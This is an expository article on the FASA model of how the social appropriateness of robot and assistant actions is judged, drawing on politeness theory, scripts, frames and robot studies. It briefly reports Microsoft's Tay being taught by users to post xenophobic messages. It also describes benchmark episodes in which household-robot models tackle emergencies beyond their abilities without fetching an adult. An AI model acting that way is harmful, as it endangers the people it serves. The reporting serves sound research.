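# How the social appropriateness of machine actions is judged from several factors

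## Social appropriateness and the five factors proposed to explain it

An action is socially appropriate when those concerned judge that it fits the occasion, the people and the customs that apply. The same joke may go down well at a birthday dinner but be out of place at a funeral. People make these judgements all day, mostly without noticing. Linguists, sociologists and psychologists have long tried to explain how. Engineers joined them once robots and voice assistants began to speak to people, approach them and interrupt them in homes, shops and hospitals.

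Bellon, Eyssel and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Sociosensitive and Socioactive Systems*, proposed that five factors together determine whether an action is appropriate: the type of action, the situation, the individual circumstances of those involved, the relations between them, and the customary standards of their group. They call this the FASA model, after "factors of social appropriateness". They wrote it with machines in mind, but most of it also applies to people.

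### What people judge

Strictly speaking, only actions can be appropriate or inappropriate, though a room, a uniform or a friendship may affect how an action is judged. Omissions count as actions here, so not returning a greeting can also be judged. There is little agreement beyond this. Bellon and colleagues gathered some forty short characterisations of appropriateness from ninety years of research and concluded that no universal definition is possible. The characterisations include saving face, meeting expectations, avoiding social dilemmas and showing one's class. The definition given above avoids this dispute by specifying who judges and what the action has to fit, while leaving open why people care whether it fits.

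Social appropriateness needs to be distinguished from related standards, first of all legality. Leaving a greeting unanswered breaks no law, but friends who notice will think something is wrong, as the sociologist Erving Goffman observed. An action could also be socially appropriate but unlawful. In one experiment that Bellon and colleagues discuss, a robot barista commented on the conversation of two café guests. A kind remark might charm both guests even if the eavesdropping and data analysis behind it were unlawful. Because legal, ethical and social questions are so closely connected in such a case, Bellon and colleagues warn against conflating them.

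An action can be socially appropriate but morally wrong when a group has bad customs. Among people who share a prejudice, a racist remark may be considered fitting, but it is still wrong. This happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, when users of the forum 4chan taught it within hours to post xenophobic messages on Twitter. The paper holds that designers should pay attention to ethical norms whatever the local custom. Conversely, a diner who lifts the dish and drinks from it wrongs nobody, but the old writers on table manners quoted by the sociologist Norbert Elias considered it the behavior of a madman.

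Roboticists often measure user acceptance, comfort or a feeling of safety when they want to know whether a robot behaved appropriately. Neef and colleagues (2023) examined whether it matters which of these substitutes is used. In two experiments with 80 participants altogether, people stood in a hallway while a robot drove towards them or past them, at distances between 0.5 and 1.1 metres from the front and between 0.2 and 0.6 metres at the side. The participants then rated on five-point scales whether the robot's motion had made them uncomfortable, whether it matched what they expected, how safe they had felt and whether the robot had come too close. Six further items covered general acceptance of the way it moved, including one on whether the motion was polite.

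The choice of question significantly changed the result, both for frontal approaches and for passing at the side. A robot can keep only one distance at a time, so a developer who aims for "safe" may program a different distance from one who aims for "as expected". None of the questions in the analysis asked directly whether the distance was appropriate. Neef and colleagues instead combined the answers into an ad hoc appropriateness scale. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it makes the substitute questions part of the definition of appropriateness.

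When several people are present, liking a machine can also differ from finding its conduct appropriate. In a field test described by Bellon and colleagues, a small humanoid robot adapted its manner to either the children or the adults in a mixed group. The children liked it whatever it said, but adults from outside the families said that in a bank or hospital it should adapt to the adults.

### From rude to over-polite

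Politeness is the concept most easily confused with social appropriateness. In *Politeness theory and relational work*, Locher and Watts (2005) distinguish the two by comparing ways of asking for a pen. "Lend me your pen" is more direct than "Could you lend me your pen?", so a theory that equates politeness with indirectness has to rank it as less polite. Yet a husband and wife may use either in many circumstances and find both equally appropriate and neither especially polite. "Oi! Pen!" looks rude in writing but can be good-humoured banter between some people. A request that begins "I wonder whether you would be so very kind" is excessive in many settings, and some hearers would call it polite but still dislike it. Locher and Watts conclude that no expression is inherently polite.

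Bellon and colleagues adopt a spectrum of behaviour from Watts's work. Rude and impolite behaviour is at one end, and people notice and mind it. The next region is broad and contains merely non-polite behaviour, which Locher and Watts call "unmarked" because nobody remarks on it. Polite behaviour comes next, and people notice and welcome it. Over-polite behaviour is at the far end, where people again notice and mind it. Appropriateness covers the two middle regions, so it includes all polite behaviour and a great deal that is not polite. Earlier theories, including the influential one by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, divided behaviour only into polite and impolite, with no room for unremarkable conduct.

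An assistant that thanks, apologises and compliments at every turn may be too polite to be appropriate, and much of its success would lie in people not remarking on its behaviour. Behaviour that goes unremarked is also awkward to measure. Locher and Watts object to asking informants for ratings because the question makes people consciously judge, on a scale from polite to impolite, something they may not have perceived in those terms at the time. The same objection applies to hallway questionnaires.

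Their own method has the opposite weakness. They interpreted five extracts from conversations where one or the other of them had been present, including a dispute within Watts's own family, so the evidence for what the other speakers felt is largely the analysts' own interpretation. They grant that the boundaries on the spectrum have no objective definition, and they offer only as a hypothesis that people react to excessive politeness much as they do to rudeness. The distinction of an unmarked middle is persuasive, but five extracts cannot show how much of everyday conduct falls into it.

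### The poliTE project and its five factors

The FASA model came out of poliTE ("Social Appropriateness for Artificial Assistants"), a joint project of Bielefeld University and the University of Siegen, funded by Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research. The project's main question was whether technical systems can and should interact in a socially appropriate way. The team searched journals, conference proceedings, and databases in psychology and engineering, ran a survey, and collected about 5,000 publications, which it put online in a searchable form. In a second phase, it sorted the material and adapted theories from psychology, philosophy, sociology, linguistics and anthropology to see what might apply to interactions between people and machines.

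Bellon and colleagues arranged their findings under five headings, which they call factors. They derived the five from a reading of the literature, not from factor analysis, the statistical technique psychologists use to extract dimensions from questionnaire answers. Each factor has a rather long official name and several components, which they call factor criteria.

| Official name | In plain words | Factor criteria |
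|---|---|---|
| Type of Action, Conduct, Behaviour, or Task | What kind of thing someone is doing or leaving undone | Time; role identities; intention; consequences |
| Situational Context | Where and when it happens, and what those present take to be going on | Place and time; framing; mediation through media or performance; participants |
| Individual Specifics | What the people involved are like, and what state they are in | Personal evaluation structures; personal characteristics; individual shaping of social roles |
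| Relations between Interacting Agents | How close, familiar or unequal they are | Familiarity and relationship aspects; intention; context |
| Standards of Customary Practice | Which habits and norms are in force among them | Habitus, meaning a group's ingrained habits; values and social norms; regulative norms, which claim ethical justification |

In what follows the factors go by shorter names: type of action, situation, individual circumstances, relations and customary standards.

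The project also coined the terms "sociosensitive" and "socioactive" for machines. A sociosensitive system detects what is socially appropriate by picking up people's needs, wishes and norms, at least where these are expressed or otherwise observable. A socioactive system acts in a socially appropriate way. A robot serving coffee at a conference would be sociosensitive if it could detect that two guests were deep in conversation, and socioactive if it then held back. In open surroundings, a system probably has to be sociosensitive to be socioactive, but a designer can narrow the surroundings until there is little left to detect. In a Japanese study that Bellon and colleagues cite, a delay of 0.3 seconds suited greetings between acquaintances, while polite greetings called for a longer pause. A machine that greets only acquaintances could use the short delay every time and still be appropriate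 without sensing anything about them.

### From a sensor reading to a verdict

The model has several layers between the world and the judgment of whether an action is appropriate. The lowest consists of observables, which are features that senses or sensors can register, such as a piece of clothing, a gesture, the distance between two people, or the loudness of their voices. An observable has no social meaning until someone interprets it, which makes it an indicator. Similarly, a laboratory can measure the phosphate content of drinking water, but the value guides nobody's action until someone reads it as a sign of water quality and sets thresholds. The interpreter adds meaning without changing the data. For example, a reading of 19 °C on a thermostat indicates a comfortable room, while the same reading on a kettle indicates that the water is not yet hot enough for tea.

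Factor criteria, such as familiarity or social role, are abstract, so people infer them from indicators. For example, an observer can infer how familiar two people are from how they stand and talk. The observer uses the criteria to draw conclusions about the factor they belong to, and then judges from the factors together whether the action was appropriate.

Loudness is the paper's social counterpart to its phosphate example. A microphone can record the volume of a conversation, but the figure means nothing by itself. If the speakers are in a library, a listener who knows this treats the volume as an indicator, relates it to the habitus of people who use reading rooms, and judges it "too loud" by customary standards. In a retirement home, individual circumstances may lead to a favourable judgment of the same volume, since it may be a considerate response to someone's poor hearing. According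 to the paper, however, a raised voice there can also come across as discriminatory, so the judgment may be unfavourable.

Social appropriateness is somewhat harder to judge from observables than water quality is. A water authority can set a threshold in advance and apply it to every sample, but the acceptable loudness of a voice depends on the situation, the people and the custom, which are the same factors that loudness was supposed to help assess. Human observers manage to make these judgments despite the circularity. Bellon and colleagues describe them as assigning meaning diffusely, sometimes before conscious thought, without reliably linking one observable to one factor. They add that some observables give no information about appropriateness. To build any of this into a machine, designers would have to simplify heavily and specify how the system should interpret each observable.

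Even the observables in the bottom layer can already involve interpretation. The paper gives clothing style as an example of an observable, from which one might infer somebody's profession or state of mind, but acknowledges in a footnote that style is already a conclusion. The real observables would be particular garments, or parts of garments, and a technical system would first need to learn what those mean in the situation.

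Two criteria, time and intention, appear under two factors each. Under the type of action, time concerns how a conversation or a familiar routine unfolds, such as how long a pause is normal, whether someone interrupts, and whether the moment for a remark has come or passed. Under the situation, it concerns the hour or the occasion. A well-paced reminder can still arrive while the person is asleep. Intention is the purpose of whoever acts under the type of action, and the interests at stake between the parties under relations, since they may be cooperating, competing or doing business. A salesperson and a friend might both pay a compliment to please someone, but the salesperson also has an interest in making a sale. The paper treats these shared criteria as evidence that the factors interlock.

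A set of tree diagrams, one for each factor, shows how the factor branches into criteria and each criterion into sample observables. A designer can read the trees in either direction. Someone whose system detects only movement would start from the observables. Physical distance, for example, appears under personal evaluation structures, familiarity and habitus, so individual circumstances, relations and customary standards may all be relevant. Someone who has already decided that familiarity matters would start there and find a list of things the system might need to register: distance, the type of greeting, the form and content of the talk, facial expressions, gestures, clothing, emblems and status symbols.

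The trees work better when read downwards, from factor to observables, than upwards. Reading downwards produces a list of features to look for, and a few unnecessary ones do little harm. Reading upwards is ambiguous nearly everywhere. The duration of a conversation occurs in the trees of three factors, and many observables (eye contact, loudness, professional attire, even party donations) appear almost word for word under both individual circumstances and customary standards. A system that has measured how far apart two people are standing can use the trees to find where to look for further evidence, but not to decide whether the people are strangers, shy, or from a place where everybody stands like that.

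### The shopper who leaves without paying

The main example is set at a supermarket till. The person at the front of the queue picks up their groceries and walks out without paying, which irritates an onlooker in the queue. The onlooker first judges the action inappropriate based on three factors: the setting is a shop, the type of action is taking goods away, and the customary standard for that action in that setting is to pay first.

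Then the onlooker notices that neither the cashier nor the security staff protest. The action and the general custom of paying have not changed, but the staff's silence is a new observable, which the onlooker may take as an indicator that all is well. Perhaps the shopper works there or owns the business. In that case, individual circumstances and relations overturn the verdict, because the shopper stands in a different relation to the shop from other customers. Or perhaps the shop lets trusted regulars open a tab. According to the paper, individual circumstances and customary standards then explain the new verdict, because a local custom replaces the general one for those customers.

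Bellon and colleagues use the scene to show that the factors depend on one another and that their weight varies from case to case, so that a single factor may decide the matter. The scene also shows an onlooker changing the verdict on a supposition, without ever learning whether the shopper is the owner. The cashier may equally have said nothing because they were looking the other way. A camera that registered only unpaid goods leaving the shop would never get past the first verdict, because changing it requires knowledge about people and arrangements that a better picture of the doorway could not supply.

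The scene also shows how loosely the labels fit. A regular whom the shopkeeper knows and trusts has a relation to the shopkeeper in the ordinary sense, and familiarity is a criterion of the factor relations. Yet the second explanation omits this factor, which another analyst might reasonably have included.

### A checklist without weights

The researchers who proposed the five factors make modest claims for them. They write that the division into five results from how people structure the world in language and action and from the aims of a particular project, and is not "naturally" given. The list of factors and criteria may be incomplete, and time could arguably be a separate factor. Because only actions can be appropriate in the strict sense, one could even treat the other four factors as part of the type of action, which would leave a single factor. The five are meant as the largest "melting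 pots" of what most often influences the judgement.

The authors also say plainly that they do not list every observable, explain why a given observable indicates what it does, or specify how fast a robot should approach or which greeting a formal occasion requires. They think a set of rules valid for all artificial assistants makes no sense. The model has no rule for weighing one factor against another, and it does not determine whether a particular action is appropriate.

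These admissions are honest, but a scheme this accommodating is hard to prove wrong. Bellon and colleagues apply it to published experiments by assigning factors to other researchers' findings after the fact. They find all five factors involved in the case of the robot barista, and it is hard to think of a result they could not have labelled. In a hallway study from 2014, people accepted a robot at about 0.8 metres from the front and about 0.4 metres at the side. Bellon and colleagues attribute this to the situation, individual circumstances and customary standards. That is plausible, but the distances had to be measured because nobody could have worked them out from those three factors.

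The researchers call their criteria a heuristic checklist and try it out on an imaginary robot that reminds the residents of a retirement home about a leisure activity. Going through the criteria one by one brings up points that an engineer might well have missed. In a German-speaking home, the robot should use the formal *Sie* with residents it does not know well. Residents who walk slowly need earlier notice. The reminder has to sound like a suggestion, because the robot has no authority to make anyone attend. And since it addresses a whole room, it may have to interrupt conversations with a short interjection first.

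The exercise also shows the method's limits. Under framing, the paper treats the occasion as informal enough for jokes and colloquial language. Under individual circumstances, it suggests that older people may expect a more formal address, and under relations it recommends a fairly neutral tone. Each suggestion is sensible, but the robot can deliver the reminder in only one tone. Because the factors have no weights, designers must choose using their own sense of what is fitting, which is the ability the model was meant to analyse.

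A checklist also does not prevent analysts from misjudging a criterion on it. The paper passes quickly over social roles on the ground that the residents are unlikely to have any role other than that of resident. But people in retirement homes are also spouses, parents, retired teachers and old rivals at cards, and some of them will care a good deal about how a machine addresses them in front of the others. The analysts considered the criterion but judged it poorly, and the procedure has no step at which the residents could have corrected them.

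Even so, designers are better off with the list. It helps them notice omissions, since a team that can describe the situation but has nothing to write under relations at least knows what information its system will lack. It also gives researchers common terms for comparing studies that measured different things, provided they treat the labels as categories, not causes. The paper seems to put the most weight on a use that comes before either of these. It argues that people who work through the criteria conscientiously will in many cases see how much a machine would have to take into account and decide not to build it.

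## Type of action and situation

Type of action and situation are the first two headings on the designer's checklist, and it is hard to fill in one without the other. For example, a thirsty dinner guest may lift a glass at any moment, but a guest joining a toast has to wait for the speaker to finish and lift the glass with everybody else. The arm makes much the same movement both times, so an onlooker has to know what is going on at the table to say which action they saw.

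This matters in practice for people who need help with eating. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes what people imagine a feeding robot doing at a meal with others. One participant wanted to be able to tell it to raise a glass for a toast. Others expected it to know how much food it is polite to take. A robot that brought the glass to the user's mouth every time would spoil the toast, even if it moved steadily.

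### Scripts and missing steps

People who walk into a restaurant know roughly what will happen and in what order. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people remember familiar activities as sequences of steps, which they called scripts. In *The FASA model*, the central chapter of their 2022 book, Bellon, Eyssel and colleagues use scripts to explain how people know which conduct fits an occasion. The script for a purchase is to order, receive and pay. The onlooker noticed when the shopper walked past the till because they expected the shopper to pay.

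Buying a loaf of bread, paying for a restaurant meal and paying a bribe all involve the same three steps. Schank explained this by proposing that people store a single memory of the scene of paying and link it to every activity in which it occurs. People therefore can't tell from the steps alone whether a payment was proper.

Psychologists call any unit of organised general knowledge a "schema", and scripts are one kind. Hiroko Nishida, whose overview Bellon and colleagues follow, describes another kind, the context schema, which comes into play before any script and guides the choice of one. Once people recognise that they are at the dentist's, they know who has which role and what happens next. Turner, who studied problem-solving by artificial reasoners, described the process in 1994 as a loop. A familiar context suggests a goal, the goal suggests a strategy, and the strategy suggests a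 script. The first step of the script may be a question to the other person, so acting is also a way of finding out what the situation is. The answer narrows down the context and makes a more specific script available.

Scripts also help to explain why omissions count as actions. At any moment a person is leaving countless things undone, and others mind only the few they had reason to expect. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of household robots in simulated homes, includes an episode that a robot can fail by omission. Walter tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine. Lily, a young child, thinks it is juice and asks for some. The robot is right to refuse, but it still fails the episode if it leaves the cup within her reach.

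The model has other criteria for an action besides its sequence of steps, and tipping illustrates them. Timing matters because money left after the meal is thanks, while the same money given beforehand looks like a request for a better table. Roles matter too, since nobody expects the waiter to tip the guest. If the recipient is an official deciding on a permit, people will suspect the giver's intention. Leaving no tip has worse consequences where waiters live on tips. To assess consequences, Bellon and colleagues ask, among other things, what power the parties have over each other and whether an institution punishes breaches.

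### What a robot would need to know to leave a tip

Bellon and colleagues use tipping to show how much everyday knowledge a machine lacks. Setting aside whether anyone should build a robot that tips, they describe what its designers would have to do. The designers would have to teach it the concept of a tip, equip it with the right sequence of actions, and extend its sensors so that it could recognise an occasion for tipping. They would also have to teach it which observable signs show when and where a tip is appropriate, and how the habit differs between cultures. Some of this is declarative knowledge, or knowledge of facts, and some is procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something, so a robot that can define a tip may still give it to the wrong person.

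The questions date from 2022, and they are no longer equally hard. A current language model can explain what a tip is and what is usual in most countries. It can also handle local customs if somebody puts them into words. Kim and colleagues tested this with 11 episodes from a simulated family's Korean New Year celebration, reversing the household's rules so that, for instance, children were served before their elders. Seven leading models had passed 57 of the 77 combinations of model and episode under the original rules, and 56 of those 57 also passed under the reversed ones. The models were evidently following the stated rules rather than habits from their training. The test covered only one family's customs, though, and the benchmark supplied the rules in advance, which a restaurant seldom does.

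Recognising whether a situation calls for a tip remains difficult, even for a robot with excellent general knowledge of tipping. The robot would have to notice details such as a saucer with the bill, a jar on the counter or a service charge in small print on the receipt, and see that they are relevant. It would also have to notice whether the owner served the food, and see that this makes a tip awkward in some places.

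### Whether machines act or only process

Many sociologists would object to calling what a robot does an action, as this report has done so far for convenience. Max Weber defined action as behaviour to which the person attaches a subjective meaning, and called it social when that meaning takes account of other people's behaviour. In an example that Bellon and colleagues borrow, sweating is mere behaviour, fetching a cold drink because one is sweating is action, and putting on deodorant to spare one's neighbours is social action.

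Machines can satisfy part of Weber's definition. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange adjust to what other algorithms do, and Rahwan and colleagues have called for a science of machine behaviour to study such cases. Bellon and colleagues accept that machines can take others into account in this way, but hold that a machine only processes, attaching no meaning to what it does and forming no wishes or attitudes of its own. They add that machines, strictly speaking, neither behave nor act if behaviour requires a living body and action requires a purpose.

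This is in tension with Bellon and colleagues' claim that only actions and behaviour can be appropriate. Together the two claims imply that nothing a machine does can be appropriate or inappropriate, even though their book is about socially appropriate machines. They avoid this conclusion by considering the people affected. Processing has effects on people, who may experience a machine as an active part of their surroundings without believing that it decides anything, and who can then judge whether what it does fits the situation. That seems right, because appropriateness depends on the judgement of those concerned. For example, a patient can tell that a robot came in at a bad moment without having a view on whether it meant to.

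People judge machines in this way when researchers ask them to. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes experiments in which de Graaf and Malle asked participants to rate how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were. Some participants rated a human agent and others a robot. One of the behaviours was a nurse bringing a large present to a sick boy in hospital. Ratings for humans and robots were similar for some behaviours and different for others. The experiments are weaker evidence that people believe robots have intentions, because the questionnaire introduced the idea and participants had to answer with a number.

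People also judge robots outside questionnaire studies. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) collects incidents that researchers witnessed or experienced themselves. In one, a humanoid robot in a conference foyer hit a visitor while gesturing as the visitor scrolled on its tablet, then carried on as if nothing had happened. The visitor thought the robot had broken a social norm by hitting them and again by not acknowledging it. In another incident, a visitor judged a robot's reply in a noisy public place by the standard for a human speaker, and thought it might have counted as harassment if the robot's programmer, who was standing beside them, had said it.

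The dispute matters more for blame. Bellon and colleagues place the final responsibility on the people who design, install and maintain a system, or who follow its suggestions. The dispute also matters for the criterion of intention. When a shop's robot compliments a customer, the shop certainly has a purpose, but it is doubtful that the robot has one of its own. Designers who reach "intention" on the checklist would do well to write down the operator's intention. Better performance by newer models does not settle whether they act in Weber's sense, because his definition concerns what the behaviour means to whoever performs it.

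### What the participants take to be going on

A situation includes a place, a time, a degree of formality and seriousness, a set of roles, and the participants' own view of what they are doing together. Bellon and colleagues treat the situation as a separate factor, although it overlaps with the other four, because people always have to decide which situation they are in. Sociologists call the result a definition of the situation. If two people define it differently, they will probably also disagree about what is appropriate.

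Erving Goffman's distinction between front stage and backstage shows that situations with different standards of behaviour can be close together. A waiter keeps to one standard in the dining room, but may slump, swear and complain about table six in the break room, where guests cannot see or hear. A robot that carries plates between the kitchen and the dining room moves between these standards many times an evening. It would do harm if it repeated the waiter's complaint in front of the guests.

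How participants define a situation also changes how they see the objects around them. The psychologist Kurt Lewin observed that soldiers in a war may see doors and furniture as fuel, though burning them would seem barbaric in peacetime. He described behaviour as a function of both the person and the environment, B = f(P, E), so neither alone is enough to predict it.

A robot can be one of these objects. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (2025) includes an interview about a delivery robot that worked first at the Expo in Dubai and later in a residential community there. Expo visitors of all ages talked to the robot, played with it and blocked its way, even though it was announcing that it had a delivery to make. If it tried to go around them, they kept playing, so the best strategy was to stop until they got bored. Residents also liked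 the robot but tried to interact with it less often. This may be because visitors saw it as an exhibit while residents saw it as a courier, but some of the difference may be due to the novelty wearing off, since the residential service ran for a year and a half.

The sociologist Clemens Kroneberg gives a more exact account of how people get from a situation to an action in *The Definition of the Situation and Variable Rationality* (2006). People first select a frame, which is their understanding of what is going on, then a script that belongs to the frame, and finally an action. They can make each selection in an automatic mode, taking whatever comes most readily to mind, or in a reflecting mode, weighing the alternatives and their likely results. For example, someone may recognise a funeral instantly and follow the usual script without thinking, but deliberate about what to say to the widow.

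People select a frame by matching what they perceive to what they already know. *Die Unbedingtheit von Regeln und Normen* (2017), a set of slides on the model, describes this as pattern recognition, in which objects in the situation serve as cues or symbols that may or may not fit a mental model. Bellon and colleagues give an example in which the fit is misleading. If everyone in a room is wearing black and weeping, it could be a funeral, a play with a funeral scene, or a meeting of a subculture trying out a ritual. These frames call for entirely different scripts. A newcomer might quietly offer condolences at a funeral, but doing so during the play would interrupt it.

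An observer who mistakes the play for a funeral may carry out every later step faultlessly, offering the right condolences in the right tone, but the better they do this, the stranger it looks. Bellon and colleagues add that selecting the correct frame often means selecting the one that others have selected. This makes it partly a coordination problem, which more accurate perception will not always solve. Errors can also occur within the correct frame, for example when a mourner from another country does not know the local script.

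Some evidence supports the model as an account of action. Kroneberg, Yaish and Stocké (2010), in *Norms and Rationality in Electoral Participation and in the Rescue of Jews*, used it to explain why people vote and why some people rescued Jews during the Second World War. Both are puzzling if people always weigh costs against benefits. They argue that people with strongly activated moral convictions do not weigh them at all, and they report supporting data. This is stronger evidence about how people select an action than about how they recognise the frame. *From Project to Action* identifies weaknesses in the model and proposes an alternative based on the work of Alfred Schütz.

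In *With a Spoon in Hand This Must Be the Eating Frame*, a 1970s paper on artificial intelligence, Charniak asked how a program could tell which frame a text calls for. The frame is easy to identify in "Fred was playing tennis." Charniak's harder example was a woman who waves while a man on stage saws her in half. Readers immediately think of a magician, though the sentence does not mention one, and it is not obvious how they do it.

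In one later approach, described in *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper learned to recognise types of scene and asked people which norms applied in each. It could then lower its voice in a library, for instance. This works as long as the place determines the frame, as it usually does in a library. It would not help in a theatre that holds a play on Friday and a memorial service for one of its actors on Saturday, because both have a stage, an audience in dark clothes and people in tears.

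### The acquaintance in a hurry

Kroneberg's model emphasizes the definition of the situation, while social information processing, a model from psychology, emphasizes the cues that people give one another and what can go wrong after somebody has noticed them. Bellon and colleagues use Döpfner's 1989 version, which has eight phases. The phases can overlap, and people may skip a phase and complete it later. Bellon and colleagues illustrate where the process can fail with the example of two distant acquaintances who meet by chance in town. They greet each other, but one is in a hurry and keeps checking the time.

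| Point of failure | What the other acquaintance might do |
|---|---|
| Perceiving and interpreting cues | Miss the glances at the watch, or take them for the habit of a fidgety person |
| Finding alternatives | Never think of simply asking "Are you in a hurry?" |
| Foreseeing consequences | Fail to see that one more story will make the other person late |
| Evaluating alternatives realistically | Reject the question as an invasion of privacy |
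| Deciding | Start the story on impulse |
| Planning the action | Mean to ask, then greet a passer-by and forget |
| Registering what actually happened | Put the other's abrupt goodbye down to a bad day, and learn nothing |

All seven failures look the same from outside because the conversation goes on too long in each case. The person in a hurry cannot tell whether the other failed to notice or was too shy to ask. To correct a fault in a person or a machine, one has to know where it lies, so Kim and colleagues scored whether a model had attempted a suitable response separately from whether its commands worked. Their benchmark has 750 scored episodes, in which a model controls a household robot, sees through its camera, hears the residents and can consult a record of the week so far. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.5% of the episodes, compared with 82.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 24.3%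 for the much older GPT-4o.

One group of episodes resembles the scene in town. A resident chats with the robot and then gives at least two signs of wanting to stop, such as a closing remark and turning away. The robot has to say a brief goodbye or nothing. Six models, each from a different developer, passed an average of 81.6% of the time on the group of ten skills that includes this one. Machines therefore do miss such cues, but not usually. However, the episodes are easier than real encounters, because the resident always gives at least two signs, while a polite person in a hurry may give only one and try to hide it. The simulation also proceeds in turns and uses still images, so it is a poor test of the quick timing that real conversation demands.

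The models averaged 66.1% on inferring what other people know and believe, compared with 87.4% on recalling people's preferences and routines. In one type of episode that tests inference, a resident has the robot throw away an apple while another resident is out. The second resident later asks for the apple, and the robot has to realise that they can't know it is gone. A machine may therefore have all the relevant facts and still misinterpret what it sees.

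Machines also show failures of foresight and realistic evaluation. In the safety episodes, the most common error was tackling an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult who was at home. Some models left broken glass on a counter. Failures to carry out a plan occur mainly in older and smaller models. In the household of an elderly couple, GPT-4o attempted a suitable response in 61.3% of episodes but passed only 27.3%, while GPT-6 Astra attempted one in 93.3% and passed 92.0%. Like two of the smaller models, GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak.

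Impulsive decisions are a less certain case. Bellon and colleagues point out that psychologists first conceived the model by analogy with computers, and later came to think that emotion inevitably influences how people process social information. A robot does not start a story because it is pleased to see someone, but it can answer too readily for other reasons. For example, the visitor who received the offensive reply in the noisy place had expected the robot to stay silent or admit that it hadn't heard properly.

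The last point of failure may be the most serious for machines, and the benchmark tests it least. The conference robot that struck a visitor apparently did not detect the blow. Kim and colleagues' models respond well when a person changes or withdraws a request, averaging about 88%, so they can take account of verbal feedback. But before every episode the benchmark gives the model a history in which the robot has behaved correctly all week, so it never tests how the model deals with a resident whom the robot has already offended.

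### Ratings of behaviours crossed with situations

The examples suggest that neither factor alone can determine whether an action is appropriate. Testing this requires ratings of several behaviours, each in several situations. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) asked 52 undergraduates to judge how appropriate each of 15 behaviours was in each of 15 situations. A second study, with 42 new participants and different methods, gave some initial support to the two concepts that Price and Bouffard had introduced to describe the first results.

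One of these, behavioural appropriateness, concerns the average for each behaviour across all situations, since some behaviours are acceptable nearly everywhere and others almost nowhere. The other, situational constraint, concerns the average for each situation, since some occasions permit almost anything and others very little. If these averages were all that mattered, one could calculate every cell from them:

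rating = overall average + adjustment for the behaviour + adjustment for the situation

Subtracting the calculated rating from the actual one gives what statisticians call the interaction, the part of the rating specific to that combination of behaviour and situation. In Price and Bouffard's data, behaviours, situations and interactions each explained a substantial share of the differences between ratings. A companion study, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (Price, 1974), sorted behaviours and situations into four clusters each and found that some clusters of behaviour were appropriate only in particular clusters of situations.

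Averaging an action's ratings across situations hides how much they differ. *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries* (Catt, 2011) describes a later survey of 6,823 people, which had the same layout and found differences between nations. Its 12 behaviours included crying, and its 15 settings included a funeral and a job interview. The average rating for crying presumably falls between the ratings for those two settings and matches neither.

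*The Search for Predictable Settings* reports that people agreed more about what others would do in a situation when it was more typical and constrained. The study was about expected behaviour rather than appropriateness, but it suggests that a robot could rely on a script more safely at a funeral than in a park.

*Read the Room* (Tuttösí, Hughson and colleagues, 2022) measured how the social appropriateness of a robot's voice depends on the setting. The researchers used projected images, lighting, music and background noise to turn a university theatre into six places to eat or drink. The robot, Pepper, played the waiter under an operator's control and followed the same short script each time: it greeted the guest, recommended the daily special and took the order. It used three voices at constant volume: its neutral voice, its faster, higher "joyful" voice, and a slow, even voice with raised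 pitch, which imitated the way people speak against noise (the Lombard effect). One student ordered while others watched, and all of them then rated from 1 to 7 how socially appropriate the voice was for the scene. There were 120 participants. The average ratings for four of the settings were as follows.

| Setting | Neutral | Joyful | "Lombard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine dining | 5.30 | 4.30 | 3.97 |
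| Lively restaurant | 4.48 | 5.68 | 4.82 |
| Noisy bar | 4.41 | 5.29 | 4.61 |
| Nightclub | 3.88 | 5.46 | 3.28 |

Across these settings the joyful voice averages 5.18 and the neutral voice 4.52, but participants preferred the neutral voice by a full point in fine dining and the joyful voice by more than a point and a half in the nightclub. The formula above wrongly predicts a higher score for the joyful voice in fine dining, at about 5.1 against about 4.4 for the neutral voice. A manufacturer who looked only at the averages would install the joyful voice everywhere, including in fine dining.

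Tuttösí and colleagues compared the voices within each setting and did not report a separate test of the interaction between voice and setting. There is little doubt that an interaction exists, though, because the order of the two voices reverses between settings and the differences are highly significant in both directions. It is less clear how well the results apply to a real restaurant, since nearly all the participants were students between 18 and 24 sitting in a theatre, and nobody was on a date or paying for dinner. In the café and the quiet bar, no voice scored significantly better than both of the others, so the choice of voice may matter little in some settings.

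The experiment varied the setting and the manner of speaking but kept the task the same. Guidelines for robots in corridors, however, list the task among the contexts that can change the right response. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), which collected ratings of robot actions in pictures of a living space, found that different features mattered for different tasks. People's ratings of vacuuming or carrying large objects depended on how far the robot was from the nearest group, while their ratings of starting a conversation depended strongly on whether the robot was facing the group.

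## Individual circumstances of those who act and those who judge

Students gave the robot waiter's joyful voice an average score of 5.46 in the simulated nightclub, but they presumably did not all agree. They heard the same voice follow the same script in the same room, so neither the action nor the situation can explain any differences between their scores.

Bellon and colleagues assign such differences to their third factor, individual circumstances, which has three criteria. The first, personal evaluation structures, is roughly a person's preferences. A driver who likes to be in charge may find an assistant that takes over the steering intrusive, while another driver is glad of the rest. The second is personal characteristics, which can be lasting, like deafness, or temporary, like a bad mood. In experiments that Bellon and colleagues cite, people who had smelled hedione, a synthetic scent,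 sanctioned their partners' behaviour in a game more than people who had not. The third is how an individual fills a social role. One grandmother expects the family to serve her first at dinner, and another would take offence if stopped from serving. Designers therefore can't deduce from society's general idea of a role how a companion robot should treat a particular user.

These criteria apply both to the person who receives an action and to whoever judges it, who may be someone else. Suppose a robot cuts up dinner for a man whose hands shake. He is content, but his daughter finds the sight humiliating. The help would no longer suit him if his hands were steady, while a nurse watching in the daughter's place might judge it differently even if his condition were the same. Studies that ask users about their own treatment do not separate these two influences. When older users give a robot low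 scores, they may need different treatment, or they may judge the same treatment more severely.

### One robot with four partners

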